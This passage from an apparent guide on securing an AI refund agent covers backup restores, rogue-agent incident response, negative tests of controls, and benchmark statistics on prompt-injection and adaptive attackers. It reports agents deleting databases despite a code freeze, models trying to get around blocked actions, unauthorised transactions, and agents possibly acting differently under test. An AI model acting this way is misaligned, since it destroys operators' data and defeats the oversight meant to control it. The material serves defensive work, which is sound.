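2. Recreate the 1,200 orders from the payment record, and mark them as incomplete so that the warehouse doesn't send out parcels with missing items.
3. Apply the 80 refunds to their orders, and add up the automatic ones to restore the running total. The code should skip any payment number it has already applied, in case it stops halfway and has to start again.
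4. Compare the result with the payment company's statement. The sums should match to the penny.
5. Fill in items, addresses and complaints from emails and other records.
6. Reopen the website to customers, and restart the agent last.

With a nightly backup, the shop can lose up to 24 hours of changes, or 12 on average if deletions are equally likely at any time. Hourly backups reduce the average to 30 minutes. Many databases can also keep a continuous log of changes, which would let the shop restore its data as it was at 16:59. But the log has to be stored where the agent can't delete it, unlike PocketOS's backups, which an agent could delete.

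### Rehearsing the restore

A team that has never restored a backup doesn't know whether it can recover its data. PocketOS learned during an emergency that its recent backups were on the same volume as the data. Practicing recovery from the loss of that volume would have revealed the problem in an afternoon.

The person setting the recovery exercise should assume the agent has used every credential it can reach. Someone who didn't build the backup system then restores the database onto an empty server, using only the written instructions. They record how long the restore took, the time of the newest record they recovered, and whether the refunds in the restored database match the payment company's statement. The exercise passes only if all three results are within limits the shop set beforehand, such as four hours to restore, one hour of lost changes, and no unexplained differences in the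 refunds.

Rehearsals should also include slow damage. Staff could plant ten wrong merges among 1,000 correct ones in a test copy, then ask a colleague to find and reverse them without disturbing the others. This usually takes longer than a full restore and depends much more on good records. The shop might run both kinds of exercise every six months, and again whenever an agent gets a new tool or the database changes hosts.

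### The NIST publication on rogue agents

An agent that is still running can damage the data again while staff restore it. The US government published guidance on stopping agents in October 2026, and Parnes (2026) criticized it in TechRadar that December, in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The "script" in that title is almost certainly *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The trade press had already presented that document as guidance on rogue agents, for example in Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

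The document requires nothing, because all ten of its practices are voluntary. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it says that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, lists the practices by stage. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.) For the shop, they might mean the following:

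| Stage | Practices | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | A stop switch outside the model, and a drill in using it |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Alerts that the agent can't switch off |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutting down unwanted activity | Saved logs and memory, and blocked tool calls |
| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before agents resume | Lower limits when the refund agent restarts |
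| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | A message to any customer whose data leaked |

Several of the detailed recommendations would suit any company that runs an agent. They include a severity scale, a way for outsiders to report problems, a quick way to block, contain or terminate an agent, and a written policy that software enforces automatically in defined scenarios. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that caused no incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, if the shop's agent tried to email one customer's record to another customer and the harness blocked it, staff should investigate even though no data left the shop.

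Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, also reports that companies should have policies on when to take a model or test offline, and that executives should help decide whether to pause or restart a project after learning the relevant risks. For the shop, it is better to involve an executive at the restart, and anyone on duty should be able to stop the refund agent without permission. An unnecessary one-hour stop would delay about 17 tickets on average, while waiting an hour for a manager could cost £3,000.

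The document covers only "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or oversight. A footnote counts actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so the document leaves out incidents caused mainly by injection. This gap matters to most agent applications. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify as a control incident, but a refund caused by an injected ticket wouldn't. When refunds start going to the wrong people, the shop won't yet know whether a ticket contained an injection, so it needs one procedure for both cases and can work out the cause later.

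Parnes objects that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The playbook tells organisations to coordinate with affected parties and accept their reports, but it is written for whoever runs the agent. A car rental company that lost its bookings because of its supplier's agent would find little in it about what to do.

More general guidance is still to come. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, which covers attacks on AI systems, misuse and malfunction. Its list of future work includes updating SP 800-61, NIST's standard guide to responding to security incidents.

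### Stopping and restarting the refund agent

NIST, NSA and CISA number the practice on evidence before the one on shutting down, but an agent that is paying out money should stop first. The shop's procedure has six steps:

1. **Halt the agent and everything it started.** The harness refuses all tool calls and sends no more prompts to the model. Staff also stop sub-agents, scheduled jobs, queued emails and any program that restarts the agent automatically.
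2. **Revoke credentials.** This includes every credential the agent could have read, as well as those it was meant to use.
3. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the logs, context windows, memory and temporary files to a system the agent never had access to.
4. **Clean the memory.** They remove anything the agent may have written or read that could cause the same behaviour again.
5. **Restore the data.** They rebuild it from a copy made before the damage began, then apply the payment record.
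6. **Restart with less authority.** The agent gets fewer tools and lower limits than it had before.

The first step, stopping the agent, has to work through ordinary code because an agent can ignore an instruction to stop. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a database despite a code freeze. The stop switch also has to reach sub-agents on other machines, so it is best placed in the gateway that all tool calls pass through. If the stop interrupts a refund, staff should ask the payment company whether it went through before trying again.

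When credentials may have been compromised, ISM-2148 recommends revoking active sessions and refresh tokens as well as the credentials themselves, because sessions and tokens can remain valid after a password change. At PocketOS, the token that needed revoking was in a file unrelated to the agent's task, so a list of the agent's official credentials would have left it out.

Evidence is easy to destroy by accident. According to documentation that The Stack quotes, Replit's rollback reverses the conversation with the agent as well as the database, so a user who rolls back before saving the conversation may erase the best record of what happened. For the same reason, staff should pause and copy the agent's virtual machine before deleting it. ISM-1731 recommends planning the response on trusted systems separate from the compromised one. If the agent can read the company's chat, staff should discuss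 the incident somewhere else.

None of the Australian Signals Directorate's September changes covers cleaning an agent's memory, and teams may well forget to do it. If the agent saves notes, staff can use the recorded sources to find every entry that came from the suspicious text, then delete those entries and any summaries made from them. If the sources are missing, erasing all memory since the last known good date is safer. The refund agent has no memory, but it will reread any injected ticket that is still open when it restarts, so staff have to move the ticket out of the queue first. Text can also survive in shared places, such as the build cache in the Cline attack. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend mapping and restricting such places in advance.

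A restored backup may also contain the cause of the incident. Staff should load it on an isolated server, search it for the planted text, and check that it doesn't bring back old permissions or revoked credentials. ISM-1732 recommends coordinating and sequencing the work to reduce the chance that an attacker gets back in. Staff should therefore fix the fault before reconnecting the restored system.

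For the first week after a restart, the shop could limit the refund agent to drafting refunds for staff to approve. If the drafts are sound, the shop could then allow automatic refunds up to £20 each and £500 a day, and return to the old limits after another two weeks. ISM-1213 recommends enhanced monitoring until there is enough evidence that an attacker is gone. After an incident with no attacker, the shop should check the repair by giving a test copy of the agent the inputs that led to the damage. The harness should block the harmful call even if the model still proposes it.

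## Testing the checks and comparing them with practice

Replaying the inputs that led to an incident tests whether the model proposes the harmful call again and whether the harness blocks it. The harness should block it every time, because ordinary code makes that decision. The model may propose the call in one run and not in the next, so the shop can only measure how often it does.

### Trying to break each control

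An auditor can easily collect evidence that a control exists, such as a written policy, a screenshot of a setting or a backup schedule. To find out whether the control works, someone has to attempt what it should prevent. Cline's maintainers could have shown an auditor that they had deleted a publishing token, but it was the wrong one. PocketOS could have shown its backups, which were on the same volume as the data.

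A negative test is a deliberate attempt to do something forbidden, and it passes if the attempt fails. For recovery, the tester causes the loss and the restore has to succeed. The shop needs at least one test for each area of its checklist:

| Area | Evidence that the control exists | Test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The agent register | Add an unregistered tool to a test harness | The next comparison with the register reports it |
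| Validation | The schema for tool calls | Send a refund call that contains `amount` twice | The harness rejects the call |
| Identity | A record that staff revoked a token | Revoke a token halfway through a ticket, then use it again | Every tool rejects it |
| Authorisation | The written refund rule | Send a second £20 refund for the same order | The harness refuses, and the payment service receives nothing |
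| Approval | The approval page | Approve £180, then change the stored call to £170 | The harness refuses to pay |
| Isolation | The sandbox's configuration | Connect to an unlisted address from inside | The connection fails |
| Logging | The log | Change one record in a copy of the log | The hash check identifies the record |
| Recovery | The backup schedule | Delete the test database with the agent's credentials | Staff restore it within the time limit, and the refunds match the payment record |

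The research wiki that OWASP publishes alongside AISVS can help a team write such tests. For each of the 191 requirements, the wiki lists the attacks the control defends against, audit steps, the evidence to collect, and known gaps, including how mature the available tools are.

A negative test can pass for the wrong reason. If a tester asks the agent for a £600 refund and the model declines, the harness never receives a call, so the refund rule goes untested. The tester should send the tool call straight to the harness instead. Each test should also break only one rule. Raising the approved £180 refund to £480 would test the approval gate poorly, because the refund rule might refuse a sum above the coffee machine's price even if no code had checked the approval. Lowering it to £170 meets every other condition, so only the mismatch with the approval can cause a refusal.

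A harness that has lost its connection to the payment service refuses every action, so it would pass several of these tests. The tester should therefore pair each forbidden action with a permitted one. The unaltered £180 refund should go through exactly once.

If the harness checks permissions only at start-up, an agent may keep relying on them after they are revoked. A tester can reveal this fault by revoking the token after one call has succeeded, but would miss it by revoking the token before starting the agent.

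### Pass or fail, or a rate

In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang separate deterministic controls from the robustness of the model. The shop should mark each checklist item as one or the other, because the mark determines what counts as a failure.

A refund limit that holds in 999 of 1,000 tests is broken, and a programmer should find the cause. Passing all 1,000 doesn't prove the code correct for every input, so testers should choose values near the limits, such as £50.00, £50.01, zero and −£1. Tests for faults that depend on timing need many repetitions, because two copies of the agent might handle the same order correctly 100 times and then both refund it. OWASP suggests building its requirements into the automated pipelines that test code before release. The shop should also rerun the tests when a tool, a credential or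 a hosting company changes.

Resistance to injection, the filter's detection and the second model's accuracy as a reviewer are all measured as rates. So is the reliability of human approval, because people also miss some dangerous requests. For each of these items, the shop needs a target, a number of trials and a date for repeating the trials.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the shop writes 300 hostile tickets and gives each one to a test copy of the agent with payments disabled. None of them causes a harmful tool call. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero. If every trial is independent and has the same chance of success, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

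(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

So the test is consistent with a success rate of up to about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly this upper limit.

If four of the shop's 400 daily tickets are hostile, a 1% success rate means one success every 25 days on average, and about a 70% chance of at least one in a 30-day month. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. To bring the bound down to one success a year, the shop would need about 4,400 trials without a success. If one of the original 300 trials had succeeded, the bound would be about 1.6%, or one success every 16 days.

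Whether one success in 25 days is acceptable depends on what the code allows the agent to do. If each success costs the shop one £50 refund, it loses £730 a year, which is probably less than the cost of running thousands more trials. If each success emails a customer's record to a stranger, 14 or 15 leaks a year would be intolerable. In that case, the shop should let code choose the recipient instead of trying to measure the model more precisely.

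Similar trials provide less information than varied ones. VentureBeat reports tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, but the rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts. Evidently, almost every attempt failed in some scenarios, while attacks succeeded quickly in others. The shop would therefore learn more from testing 300 different scenarios once each than from testing 30 scenarios ten times each.

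The result also applies only to the version tested. A new model, prompt or tool description can raise or lower the rate, so the shop has to start counting again. It is even less safe to assume that real attackers will write tickets like the ones in the test.

### From AgentDojo to competition attacks

Researchers have measured many defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. It is still useful for comparing one model with and without a defence, but it is outdated as a measure of the strongest models, because fixed attacks can't distinguish between models that all resist them. GPT-5.5, for example, resisted every attack that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran. OpenAI has dropped two of its own older injection tests because recent models score too well on them.

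Anthropic and OpenAI both now report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The attacks come from public competitions in which people write injections against leading models. Gray Swan kept attacks that worked on several models. The attacks are meant to make an agent leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or move money. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such competition. They include staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

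Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, covers 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from the same week, uses a similar set of 1,810. Both give the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

| Model | Attacks in the set | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,804 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,804 | 4.8% |
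| Claude Fable 5 | 1,804 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,804 | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | 27.0% |

Most of the other non-Anthropic models in the 1,804-attack test had rates between 24% and 53%. The kind of task also matters. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases when it operated a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it used tools. The refund agent is closest to the tool-use scenarios, so the shop would get the wrong impression from the average alone.

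Small differences between models mean little here. Gray Swan ran the tests, but the developers published the results and chose some of the conditions. Anthropic's models had the company's general blocking classifiers but no protection specific to injection, while other companies' models may have had extra safeguards. Contestants also tailored their entries to the models they attacked directly, so those models tend to do worse than models released later. Anthropic therefore leaves them out.

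Results for a single model can change when the test does. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5, compared with 4.8% in the September card. By September, Anthropic's results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that they publish different injection tests, which makes quick comparisons unreliable.

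OpenAI's internal tests use attacks written by GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is 0.21%. TechRepublic notes that these percentages are success rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

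New models come out every few weeks. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model does about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported, but Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 followed in November. A team should check the results for the exact model it uses and rerun its own tests before switching models.

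### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which found that stronger attacks adapted to the defence bypass protections against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules). The main weakness of the shop's 1% bound is that it is based on 300 tickets written in advance, whereas a fraudster can rewrite a ticket that fails.

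Gray Swan's Shade is an automated attacker that improves its injections as it learns which ones succeed. Gray Swan trained a stronger version on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then ran it against newer models on the same scenarios. It had 200 attempts at each. Some runs also used probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them:

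| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken at least once with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the probes stopped about four in five of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

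Anthropic's cyber security classifier sends some Fable 5.1 requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack went through that model. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the classifier had redirected about 64% of the requests, perhaps including the most dangerous ones, so those 2,826 may not be a fair sample. This is a reason for the shop to test the service it will use, including any fallback model, rather than rely on the result for the model named in the contract.

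Anthropic considers this a highly permissive test. The attacker trained on the same scenarios it was later tested on, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target works and risks detection with every attempt. That objection applies less to the refund agent, because a fraudster can see which attempts get a refund. The shop can limit attempts by sending all of a customer's tickets to staff after, say, three suspicious ones.

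Results were much better for agents that operate a screen or a browser. Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 across 14 scenarios with a graphical interface. In 110 browser environments, with ten attempts in each, attacks succeeded 29 times without safeguards and never with auto mode, which combines probes with a review of the agent's actions. Ten attempts in the same environment are hardly independent. If each environment counts as one trial, the absence of successes with auto mode suggests an upper bound of 2.7% on the success rate, compared with about 0.3% if all 1,100 attempts count separately. Anthropic had also developed the browser attacks against an older model and didn't adapt them to the new one.

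People who test an agent by hand will probably underestimate the danger. OpenAI compared the automated attacker GPT-Red with human attackers in indirect injection scenarios against an older model, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans in 13%. A small team without an automated attacker can at least show its testers the result of each attempt and give them time to revise their attacks.

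Testers can also run the tests incorrectly. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" for earlier system cards had let the models think. The shop should keep the settings and full records of its own tests so that someone can find an error like this later.

An adaptive attacker makes no difference to a test of the refund limit, because the test already assumes that the attacker has complete control of the model.

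### Failures without an attacker

Injection tests don't measure how often an agent makes a mistake or oversteps its task without being attacked. OpenAI tests for this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. Each task can be completed safely. The rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra. When the instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 7.4% for Sol and 4.3% for Astra.

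OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates don't predict how often the agents would fail in an ordinary office. The policy clearly helped but didn't work every time, so the shop should include confirmation rules in its instructions and also have the harness enforce them. Its trials should include honest but confusing tickets, such as one from a customer with two orders for the same lamp at different prices.

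The trials should also continue after a refusal, because the agent may try to get around it. OpenAI tested what its models do after the automatic reviewer in Codex blocks an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning in the environment, such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

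OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may adapt their behaviour to situations that look like important tests, because designers optimise them to do well on those tests. The shop can check for this by comparing its test results with its production logs. If the harness refuses two calls per 1,000 ordinary tickets in testing but 20 per 1,000 in production, the test tickets don't represent the real ones well, or the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

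### Which controls deployed agents have

Published measurements of deployed agents mostly cover controls that researchers can observe from outside or find in code. Authentication is one of the easiest to observe, and the scans of MCP servers found many that required none. Access control inside tools is harder to check because it requires analyzing source code, as Santra and colleagues did. The main figures on approvals come from a vendor, Anthropic.

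These measurements don't describe a typical agent application. An internet scan misses servers on private networks, which may be better or worse protected. It also can't show whether a company has ever restored a backup, or whether the harness repeats its policy check on every call.

A manager's answer to a survey is, at best, evidence that a control exists. Managers will give a more flattering answer to "Do you back up the data your agents can change?" than to "When did you last restore it, and how long did that take?" Many security surveys come from companies that sell the controls the surveys report as missing. Their figures can still be accurate, but a reader should find out who answered, how the company chose them, and whether anybody tested the controls.

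### Whether checklists reduce incidents

Benchmark experiments support some individual checklist items, such as removing functions that a task doesn't need and checking each tool call against a policy, but they measured only single controls. Scans and code audits count faults in real systems, not the resulting incidents. Neither kind of evidence shows whether companies that complete a checklist have fewer incidents.

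Comparing incident counts between companies that use a checklist and those that don't would be misleading. Careful companies are more likely to use a checklist, and they might have fewer incidents even without one. They may also appear to have more, because they keep better logs and notice incidents that other companies miss. "Uses AISVS" could also mean anything from reading the document to passing every test at Level 2.

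A fairer study would introduce the checklist to teams at different times, in random order, and measure harm without relying on the teams' own logs. For refund agents, it could use the losses shown in the payment company's statements. If 10% of agents normally had a serious incident each year and the checklist halved that, researchers would need about 430 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller studies could instead count near-misses, which are more common, provided both groups recorded them in the same way.
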